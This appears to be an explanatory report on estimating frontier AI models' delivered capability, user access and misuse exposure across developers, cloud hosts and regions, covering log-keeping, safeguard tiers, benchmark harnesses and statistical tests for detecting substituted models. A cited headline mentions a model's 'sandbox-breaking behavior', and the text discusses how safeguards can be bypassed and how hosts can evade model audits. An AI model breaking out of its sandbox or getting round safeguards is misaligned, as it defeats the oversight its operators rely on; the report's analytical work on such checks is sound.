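# Estimating the Total Capability, Access and Misuse Exposure of Frontier AI Models Across Developers, Cloud Providers and Countries

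## What has to be counted, and who holds the records

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines them by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power. Under either definition, a model can stop counting as frontier once newer models overtake it. In late 2026 the group included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

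Judging how much these models matter, for good or ill, requires estimating what they can do for their users, how many users they have, and how much harm some of those users do with their help. Nobody has a complete record of any of this. Users reach a model through several companies, each of which keeps its own records, and some copies run where no company records their use.

### The companies and the routes

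The developer is the company that trained the model. A host, usually a cloud provider, runs another company's model and sells access to it. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts Anthropic's Claude models through its Amazon Bedrock service. A reseller buys access and sells it on. Many other companies build products on models they neither train nor host.

A route is one way of reaching a model. It may be the developer's own app, a host, a reseller, a product built on the model, or a downloaded copy. It may also be the developer's API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends text to the model and receives answers. Only open-weight models can be downloaded, because their developers publish the parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model.

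Safeguards limit what a model will do for a user. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, screening prompts and answers with separate programs (classifiers), and checking who the customer is. They matter to the estimate because different users may get different capabilities from the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as one underlying model. Vetted security teams and life scientists get Mythos, while Fable, the version for wider release, has safeguards that block or weaken its work in risky areas such as cyberattack and biology. An estimate needs the model's delivered capability, which is what it can do for a given user on a given route, with that route's safeguards, tools and limits. A laboratory score with the safeguards off may be much higher.

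### One request and its records

Suppose an insurance company uses Claude Fable 5.2 through Amazon Bedrock and buys its cloud services from a reseller. An employee asks the company's internal assistant to check some code. The assistant sends the text to Bedrock, AWS's machines run the model, and Bedrock returns an answer.

The insurer can see the most. If it keeps logs, it can know which employee made a request, why, and what the model returned. Cloud providers supply tools for this logging. Google Cloud, for instance, lets customers save samples of their requests to Claude and the responses in their own database. But the insurer sees only its own use and has no reason to publish those records.

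AWS, the host, has the text of the request and the account that sent it. For the Fable models, it keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have people review them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. For Claude Opus 4.8, an older model on the same service, it keeps nothing. AWS probably doesn't know which employee sent the request, because the request arrives under the insurer's account. When automatic checks find a possible violation, AWS emails the address on the account to ask about it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If the account holder were a software firm with a million users, they might well appear in AWS's records as one customer.

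How much a reseller can see of a customer's use depends on who owns the account. In a post for its partners, AWS describes two arrangements. In the first, the reseller owns the accounts and sells the use of them. A query about suspicious use would then presumably go to the reseller, and AWS may know little about the insurer. In the second, the insurer owns the accounts it works in and the reseller receives the bill. A newer option from AWS (2025) lets a reseller take over the bill while the customer also keeps full control of its top-level account. Cloudvisor, a reseller, says it gets the billing information it needs for invoices and has no access to customers' workloads or data. Cloudvisor is describing its own service, but its claim fits the billing arrangements that AWS describes.

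Anthropic, which made the model, may see less of this request than any of the others. AWS copies a developer's software into accounts that AWS owns and operates, and AWS's *Data protection* states that developers cannot enter those accounts and so have no access to logs, prompts or answers. Anthropic therefore has to learn about the insurer from someone else. Any statement about who holds the records needs a date, because the arrangement has changed. In June 2026 AWS required customers of certain models to allow their text to be shared with the developer, but by November it called that setting a legacy one and said that it shared nothing.

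A regulator normally sees nothing of the request. The one narrow exception on Bedrock is that AWS may report apparent child sexual abuse material it detects in an image to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another authority. Otherwise, regulators depend on legally required disclosures, voluntary disclosures and incident reports. The World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30% of those countries.

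If the insurer moves to Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for selling access to models, different companies hold the records. Anthropic operates the Claude models there, on either Microsoft's infrastructure or its own. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that Anthropic reviews flagged content and holds usage and billing data. Microsoft sends the bill and says it handles infrastructure and identity data. For OpenAI's models on Foundry, however, Microsoft says that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI. Google Cloud had a third arrangement in August 2026, when it required users of Fable 5 to let it share their text with Anthropic.

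So what a developer's records cover depends on the developer and the cloud. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private machine, neither the developer nor any host has a record of its use.

### Three totals and their units

Capability here means delivered capability, which can be measured as the share of a named set of tasks that a user can complete with the model through a stated access route on a stated date. It has a "total" only in a loose sense, because scores cannot be added across models. Two models that each solve 60% of a test may together solve anywhere from 60%, if they fail on the same tasks, to 100%, if they have no failures in common. Somebody therefore has to measure, or at least bound, what a user can do with several models combined.

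Access can be measured by number of users or by volume of use. Users are the people or organisations able to use a model on a given date, or those who did use it in a given week or month. Volume is usually measured in tokens, which are fragments of text often shorter than a word. A person who asks for one recipe a week and a programmer whose software agents run all night each count as one weekly user, but the programmer may use many thousands of times as many tokens.

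Misuse exposure is the expected number of harmful events, of a stated kind and over a stated period, that a model materially helps. For example, it could be the expected number of computer break-ins per year in which the model's help made a real difference. "Expected" means a probability-weighted average, so the figure can be a fraction, such as 0.02 a year. Each kind of harm needs its own figure, since a total that combined romance scams with biological weapons would not be useful. Exposure differs from marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. Marginal risk can fall without any change to the model, because competitors catch up.

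A model can add a lot to one of the three totals and little to another. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model named Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 partners had access at first, and the company announced about 150 more in June. ChatGPT, by contrast, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

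An example with invented numbers shows how much access affects exposure. Fifty vetted organisations each give a very capable model to 100 people, while a much weaker model is available to 1.2 billion people. In both groups, one person in 100,000 attempts one break-in a year. The 5,000 vetted users therefore make 0.05 attempts a year, and if the model materially helps with half of them, exposure is 0.025 assisted attempts a year, or one every forty years. The weaker model's users make 12,000 attempts a year, and if it materially helps with one in a hundred, exposure is 120 a year. The stronger model is fifty times as likely to help with an attempt, but its exposure is about one five-thousandth of the weaker model's.

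However, this conclusion depends on the type of harm. If an attack is so difficult that the weaker model never helps with it, the 12,000 attempts to misuse that model add nothing to the exposure, which comes entirely from the fifty organisations and anyone who steals a login from them. The assumption that vetted staff misbehave at the same rate as everybody else is also doubtful, since vetting is meant to lower that rate. Ranking models by capability alone, or by number of users alone, gives the wrong order for one of these two types of harm.

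### Able to use, and uses

A catalogue listing does not show how many customers can use a model, or how many do. When AWS published *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), the model was open only to organisations on an initial allow-list, in a single US region. An analyst who took the announcement to mean that every Bedrock customer had access would have been wrong about nearly all of them. An ordinary AWS account also cannot call the Fable models until someone with the right permissions changes a setting to allow AWS to retain and review the text. Published figures rarely separate the at least two states between a model being listed and being used, which are that a customer is eligible for it and that the customer has switched it on.

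ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and more people than that must be able to use it. Fewer get its strongest functions. About 100 million people pay, and when OpenAI extended its always-on agents to the $20-a-month plan in December 2026, it did not say whether people without a subscription would ever get them. One app can therefore provide different levels of capability to different numbers of people.

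Models and people also need separate counts. Foundry's list of Claude models had eighteen entries in November 2026, but two of them, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same model. The models' users can overlap, because one customer may use a cheap model for routine work and an expensive one for hard problems. Counting organisations does not show how many people have access either, since "fifty partners" could mean a few hundred engineers or many more.

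### Three errors that recur

Leaving out an access route makes a total too low. A count of Claude's users based on Anthropic's own logs would miss everyone on Bedrock, including the insurer. A count based on hosts' records would miss people who use the developer's own app. Both would miss unofficial access, meaning use that breaks the developer's terms or regional limits, for instance through a false account.

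Double counting makes the total too high. Berry (2026), in *Data Risks*, reports that in January 2026 Microsoft began switching on Claude by default for some features of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. Anthropic processes requests from these features, mostly in data centres that belong to AWS or Google. One person asking one question may then count as a Copilot user at Microsoft, as traffic at Anthropic and as rented computing capacity at a cloud provider. Each of the three figures can be right, but adding them together counts the same use more than once.

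Mixed definitions can push a total in either direction, and they are harder to spot because each number looks plausible on its own. In June 2026 OpenAI reported one billion monthly users of ChatGPT. In August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, it reported one billion weekly users. That was real growth, because a weekly count leaves out people who use the service only once or twice a month, but a comparison that ignored the difference between monthly and weekly users would show none. In an earlier announcement OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users, 50 million subscribers and an API volume of 15 billion tokens a minute. These measures of use cannot be converted into one another without further assumptions.

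Comparisons between companies are worse. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it disclosed about 40 million customers without dividing them into consumers and businesses. ChatGPT has thirty times as many weekly users, but Mediasat also gives Anthropic's revenue as $17 billion in the latest quarter and OpenAI's as $10 billion a quarter. A business with ten thousand staff may be one "customer" in Anthropic's count and ten thousand "users" in OpenAI's. These errors sometimes offset one another, but no one should rely on that, because their sizes are unrelated.

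### The order of work

The estimator first lists every access route, because any route left out will be missing from all later figures. The next step is to assess the capability of each model on each route, and then of several models used together. The estimator can then count users across services and remove the overlaps. Where companies publish no user counts, or publish counts that can't be compared, their revenue and computing capacity provide an indirect estimate of usage volume.

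Those figures are needed before access can be divided among countries and corrected for resellers, false accounts and copied models, which official regional numbers leave out. Misuse exposure comes after both steps, since it depends on who has access and on what the model will do for them. The next step is to check which of the missing figures the law already requires some company to report, and to whom. It is worth combining the parts into one estimate, with a range that reflects the uncertainty, only after that. Once it is clear how the estimate is built, it is easier to judge how governments and companies have fared when they acted on partial figures, and how far to rely on even a good estimate.

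## Listing every route by which a model is offered

An inventory of access routes is a table with one row for each way of reaching a model. Each row records the exact version, the safeguards, the regions served, the eligible customers and the company that keeps the logs. Each row also needs a date, because any of these details can change while the model's name stays the same.

### Where to look, and in what order

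The first source to check is the developer's page for the model, which gives the exact name, the release date and usually some of the routes. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains which organisations may apply for Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions. The next source is the developer's list of supported countries. It covers the developer's own app and API, and a host may have a different list.

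A document on another subject sometimes lists more routes than the model page. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a system that checks for misuse while business customers keep the stored text in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) named seven services that would support it. Three were Anthropic's own: its API platform, its Enterprise plan and its programming tool, Claude Code. Two were on Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Google and Microsoft had one each. Press reports tend to be less detailed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* listed AWS as a single route for Fable 5.2, but AWS sells Claude in two ways that need separate rows. AWS runs the models on Bedrock, whereas Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS and the customer pays through AWS, according to AWS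 (2026).

The next sources to check are the catalogues of Bedrock, Foundry and Google Cloud, where a good entry supplies most of the information for a row. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the Bedrock entry for that model as it stood in early November 2026, gives the launch date, the content restrictions, the data retention setting and a list of 33 AWS regions. It also gives three identifiers that a customer's software can use to call the model: a plain one, one for routing within North America and one for routing worldwide. An analyst who counted identifiers would therefore count this model three times.

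The list of regions shows where customers can send requests from, not necessarily where the model runs. In 27 of the 33 regions, including São Paulo, the only option is global routing, which means that AWS may run the model anywhere in the world. The other six, in the United States and Canada, can also keep a request within North America. Only the Virginia region can process a request within the region itself, and only through one of Bedrock's two endpoints (the web addresses that customers' software connects to).

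A host can publish contradictory information about the same model. In a short announcement of Fable 5 in June 2026, AWS said that Bedrock kept customers' data within AWS's infrastructure. In a longer launch post, it said that customers had to agree to data sharing before using the model, and that their data would then leave AWS's security boundary. The longer post is more credible on this point because it included the commands for changing the setting. AWS had dropped the sharing requirement by November, so the last column of the Bedrock row would have needed a correction within five months, even though the model was still called Fable 5.

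Routing services, such as OpenRouter, come after the hosts. They sell one API through which customers can reach many developers' models, and they pass each request to a host or developer. The row should name the company that runs the model, because otherwise the same request may be counted once for the routing service and again for the host. Testing is the only way to check that the model named in a listing is the one that responds.

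Large products built on the model are harder to find, because their makers have little reason to advertise a supplier. Two useful places to search are the developer's customer announcements and the product's documentation on how it processes data.

Government and vetted-partner programmes come last, partly because companies often announce them later than the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and three weeks later its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced another route, through Bedrock in AWS GovCloud, a separate set of AWS regions for US government work. An inventory from launch day would have missed this route. GovCloud was the first place where approved customers could use Mythos on work subject to US arms export rules.

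The inventory should mark entries that rest on weak evidence. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reports that OpenAI agreed in October to sell its models through Google Cloud. CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site, so the inventory should list the route as "reported, unconfirmed" until Google's catalogue or OpenAI confirms it. Other new routes may only add a way to pay. In November, OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* listed ChatGPT Enterprise as available in AWS Marketplace, AWS's online shop for other companies' software, but that alone doesn't show that AWS runs the model or holds any logs.

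### One name, several products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model under two names, as are their 5.2 successors. The name Fable 5 also covered more than one product. The Decoder reported that select researchers would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards. The model therefore came in at least three forms, and two Fable 5 users could have received very different help with a dangerous biology question.

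The safeguards column should also record what happens to a blocked request. When Fable 5.2 blocks one, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). For someone who wants a working exploit, Fable 5.2 is therefore at most about as capable as Opus 4.8, unless the safeguards fail. Block rates also vary by version, and in early testing on Anthropic's own products, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1.

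Bedrock may handle blocked requests differently. AWS's June post said Opus 4.8 would answer them, but the November entry for Fable 5 says the API returns a refusal. AWS may have changed the behaviour, or the two pages may describe different set-ups. Under the June terms, AWS charged Opus prices for Opus's answers, so a customer could in principle work out from its bill how often the weaker model had answered.

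An analyst cannot rely on a model's name to identify which version is being offered, because OpenAI does not name restricted and permissive versions consistently. It used the name GPT-6 Astra for both. Before the launch in September 2026, OpenAI said that a group of testers would get access for advanced cybersecurity work first, followed by defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that the version for paying ChatGPT users, API customers and AWS would refuse "advanced cybersecurity tasks". An invoice for "GPT-6 Astra" could therefore refer to either version. A month earlier, OpenAI had offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol under a separate name, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

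Even the public version of Astra behaved differently by route. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), when a safeguard flagged an action in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user might be able to review it. Through the API, the task would stop.

Each new model version needs its own row in the table, because its restrictions may differ from those of the version before. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented two new models in November 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default restrictions, and it acknowledged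 that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. The capability available to an ordinary security researcher therefore fell even though the underlying model was stronger, and an analyst who changed only the version number in the table would get the direction of that change wrong.

A family name can refer to several models. Between 22 September and 26 October 2026, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra to the release list on its website, as well as a plain "GPT-6" for all ChatGPT users. A product advertised as using GPT-6 could be running any of these, which differ in price and ability.

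### A worked inventory

The table applies the method to the model that Anthropic sells as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, using information published up to 30 November 2026. "Not checked" means that a public document may well have the answer, not that the company keeps the information secret.

| Route | Version | Safeguards | Regions | Eligible customers | Keeper of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
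| Claude app and Claude Code | Fable 5.2 | Cyber and biology classifiers; older models answer blocked requests | Not checked | All users, according to Anthropic | Anthropic; exceptions for business customers not checked |
| Anthropic's API | Fable 5.2 | Same classifiers; handling of blocked requests not checked | Not checked | Developers | Anthropic; exceptions for business customers not checked |
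| Amazon Bedrock | Fable 5.2 | Not checked; Fable 5 returns a refusal, according to AWS | Not checked; 33 for Fable 5 | Customers who let AWS retain and review text | AWS, for up to 30 days |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Probably Anthropic, which operates it |
| Microsoft Foundry | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Anthropic for usage and flagged content; Microsoft for identity data |
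| Google Cloud | Fable 5.2 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked; Google shared Fable 5 text with Anthropic in August |
| Claude Security | Mythos 5.2 | Use only through a code-scanning product | Not checked | Claude Enterprise customers, according to Help Net Security | Not checked |
| Anthropic's verification programmes | Mythos 5.2 | Fewer restrictions than Fable | Not checked | Approved organisations in cybersecurity and life sciences | Not checked |
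| AWS GovCloud | Mythos 5.2 | Not checked | GovCloud (US) | Verified US public-sector security teams | Not checked |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Claude, version not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Routing services | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Despite its many gaps, the table is useful because it includes routes that an analyst might otherwise miss. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use Mythos 5.2 without joining a verification programme, through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether somebody has fixed them. An analyst would most easily leave out this route, because most accounts describe Mythos as a model for vetted organisations. Access through Claude Security is narrower than free use of the model, but it extends to customers who would not appear on the programme's membership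 list.

The rows also overlap. A US agency applies through the Cyber Verification Program and then uses Mythos in GovCloud, so it belongs in two rows, one for how it became eligible and one for where the model runs. The inventory can therefore show which groups of users to count, but adding up its rows would count some users twice.

### Ecosystem Graphs

The best-known earlier attempt to map such connections is Ecosystem Graphs, a project by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University. It treats AI as a network in which the nodes are datasets, models and applications, and the links are dependencies between them. These dependencies can be technical, such as the use of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine, or social, such as Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI as a company. The project also records details of each node, such as its licence. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023) counted 64 datasets,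 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, with 356 links between them. The project later grew to 568 nodes from 117 organisations.

A network graph can show indirect routes to a model that a flat list hides. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gave the example of GPT-4's API, which powered Microsoft 365 Copilot, which was part of Microsoft Word. Someone drafting a letter in Word could be using OpenAI's model from two steps away. The graph also shows hubs, which are nodes with unusually many connections, where a change of safeguards could affect many products at once.

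The graph, however, leaves out most of what the inventory needs for estimating access. A link from Copilot to GPT-4 doesn't show which version Copilot uses, which safeguards apply, which regions are covered, or who keeps the logs. The seventy applications must also have been a small share of the products built on these models, even in 2023.

The founders hoped that volunteers would keep the graph up to date, but it is unclear whether anyone still does. An analyst using it should look for the newest entries first, and should not assume that a missing link means there is no dependency. The graph's structure is still a good template for recording layered products, which a table with one row per route handles badly.

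### How an inventory fails

Private contracts leave gaps that searching cannot fill. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the organisations that would get early access to Astra's restricted capabilities. The programme still needs a row, with "undisclosed" under eligible customers. An analyst who leaves it out is counting the people with the strongest version as zero, and those people may matter more than everyone else for the most difficult attacks.

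Products that don't name their model can also be attributed to the wrong developer. A company can change its supplier and keep the product's name, as Microsoft did when it began switching on Claude by default in parts of Copilot. An analyst working from the 2023 graph would assign all of Copilot's use to OpenAI. If the product's maker won't say which model it uses, the row should list the candidates.

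Catalogue entries differ by region, as AWS warns at the top of its pages. GovCloud and the AWS European Sovereign Cloud are separate from the ordinary regions, so a page that is right for Virginia may be wrong for either of them. Regional availability also changes over time. Fable 5 launched on Bedrock in June in two regions, Virginia and Stockholm, and an analyst who relied on the launch post in November would have missed most of the regions that offered it by then.

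Catalogues and lists keep old models for a long time but sometimes omit important ones, so they can't be relied on as full inventories. In October 2026 Amazon pointed readers to information on sixteen Claude models on Bedrock, going back to Sonnet 4. Mythos was not among them, although in June AWS had announced a limited preview on Bedrock of Mythos 5, the model with the fewest restrictions.

A model is rarely withdrawn from every route at once. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reports that OpenAI set 23 December 2026 as the date for removing GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT's Chat, Work and Codex. That date covers three rows of the list, but the API and any outside products built on GPT-5.6 need separate confirmation before an analyst deletes their rows. One user complained that GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model still usable for cybersecurity research.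 This is a single remark, but it fits with OpenAI's tighter restrictions on the newer models, and it suggests that old models can still matter.

A current listing can omit past interruptions in access. Bedrock's November entry for Fable 5 gives 9 June as the launch date and "Active" as the status, but does not mention that the model was suspended in June. To establish who had access on a past date, a researcher has to find a copy of the catalogue from that date and check it against news of interruptions.

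## Measuring capability, for one model and for several together

Each row of the inventory needs a figure for what the model can do on that route. Published benchmark scores are the natural starting point, but each score depends on the tools the model could use, how much of its earlier work it could remember, how long it could think, how much money the testers spent and which safeguards were on. A user whose set-up differs in any of these may get much more or much less capability than the score suggests.

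### What changes a score

Testers connect a model to a test through software called a harness. The harness shows the model each task, carries out the actions the model chooses and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can matter. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions, scored by how few actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two best scores for the model on the same day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long conversations (compaction) to make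 room.

The table gives the score and total cost, to the nearest thousand dollars, at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model works on a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
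| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than in its best Standard run. Memory mattered far more than effort on this test. Effort made a large difference only in the Standard harness, and more effort did not always help there, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. Cost did not indicate capability here either, because the best Standard run was also the cheapest.

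OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and the software used compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

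The right figure for the inventory depends on the route. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, so the Provider Adapter score is probably closer to what people get there. A customer whose software calls the API without those settings may get something closer to the Standard score. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different developers, because every model runs under the same conditions.

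Comparing scores from different harnesses gives badly wrong results. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that many outlets had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had done the same. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness. That comparison makes Astra's score about thirteen times Sol's, but on the same harness it was about eight times as high.

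Giving a model tools changes what its score measures. In a further trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In one maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then others for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats results from this set-up as the combined performance of the model and its tools. That combined performance is the right measure of delivered capability wherever the route supplies such tools, as programming products do.

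Budget can matter as much as tools. FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were unsolved when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compiled the set in August 2026. The model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

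Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups, which brought the total to five. The proofs or disproofs of the three extra problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the $300 limit would have ruled them all out. Luck also played a part, as Astra solved one problem in all six attempts but two others in only one attempt out of three.

The successful attempts cost little compared with the more than $220,000 spent on all the attempts together. That total works out to about $44,000 per problem solved, because nobody knew in advance which problems Astra could solve. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per problem solved. Any statement of what a user can do with Astra on these problems therefore needs to specify a budget. Epoch keeps 3% (two of 68) as the official score because the extra attempts did not follow the fixed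 rules.

The form of the answer affects the score too. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on unit distances, with an 18-page proof, but a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines of code. A model could therefore find a proof and still fail this benchmark because it couldn't write the proof in Lean. The benchmark probably understates what the model can deliver to a mathematician who would accept an ordinary written proof.

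Two scores on the same test may come from different questions. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why Epoch AI's results on its older FrontierMath benchmark differed from OpenAI's: OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, spent more computing power on each answer, or tested on an earlier set of 180 problems where Epoch used 290. In January 2026, Epoch also found errors affecting two of the hardest problems and corrected earlier scores. The record for each score should therefore include the test version.

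An estimate of misuse needs one score with safeguards and one without, since most users meet the safeguards and a few get around them. Testing the public version and counting each refusal as a failure shows what an ordinary user gets, but not what the model would do for someone who got past the safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that safeguards can hide the full extent of a model's capabilities, and that limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too few results to be statistically reliable. Testers can judge those capabilities better using a version that does not refuse, with the classifiers switched off. They also need time, but two outside bodies, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

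### Checking that a route serves the model it names

All of this assumes that the route runs the advertised model. Customers see only the text that comes back, and a host or reseller can save money by running a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores the parameters with less precision and so needs less memory.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this into a five-step statistical test that compares answers from a source the auditor trusts with answers from the API in question.

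1. The auditor picks about 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues used fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue them.
2. The auditor collects about ten short answers per prompt from each source, with the same settings, which makes 250 answers from each.
3. The auditor compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same character or token. This gives an average for pairs of trusted answers, an average for pairs of API answers and an average for mixed pairs.
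4. The auditor adds the averages for the two unmixed kinds of pair and subtracts twice the average for the mixed pairs. The result is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between the two sources. It should be close to zero if they serve the same model in the same way.
5. The auditor shuffles all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets and repeats the calculation, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a result as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

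As an invented example, suppose two trusted answers match in 10 positions on average, two API answers match in 11, and a mixed pair matches in 8. The result is 10 + 11 − (2 × 8) = 5. If only three of 1,000 random splits give 5 or more, chance is a poor explanation.

In trials on models that Gao and colleagues had quantised or watermarked themselves, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It did better when a different model had been substituted, detecting every swap except some between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three in four.

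In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 endpoints serving open-weight Llama models at nine companies and flagged 11: four from Perplexity, three from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. No audit cost more than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and the researchers did not share results with any of the companies before publication.

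A flag shows that the outputs differ, but not why. The host may have quantised the model, changed a setting or made a mistake in its software. The difference can be large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as the original differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. These results are more than two years old and cover only Llama models, so a current inventory should not present them as findings about those hosts.

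The test also depends on having a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, the auditor can run the published copy. For a closed model such as Claude, the only reference is the developer's own API, so the auditor can compare Bedrock's answers with Anthropic's but has no independent reference for checking Anthropic's API. The auditor can at least use saved answers from an earlier date to check whether that API has changed. According to *DiFR* (2025), a later method, the Rank-based Uniformity Test, requires the auditor to run a reference model locally and access its internal probabilities. Outside auditors can therefore use it only on open-weight models.

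A dishonest host can make detection much harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, applied the same kind of test to hosts that use the quantised model for only some requests. When a host did this for one request in five, the test flagged it hardly more often than it would flag an honest host. With smaller models, the test did poorly even when the host used the quantised model for every request. A host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model what it is does not help much, because the host can add a hidden instruction to give another name.

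The alternatives need the host's cooperation. Some APIs return the probability the model gave to each token, which is a much stronger signal than the text, but in March 2025 neither Anthropic nor Bedrock provided these probabilities. Cai and colleagues thought secure hardware was the most robust answer. It can certify which model a machine is running, but the host has to choose to install it. In their trial, it reduced throughput by less than 3% when the machine handled many requests at once.

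The evidence of substitution is strongest for unofficial services. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, which sell access to closed models in regions where the developer does not, without documenting where they get that access. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in all, using a tool that sends fixed questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24, the closest match was not the model on sale. At two services, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled a small open-weight model, GLM-4-9B.

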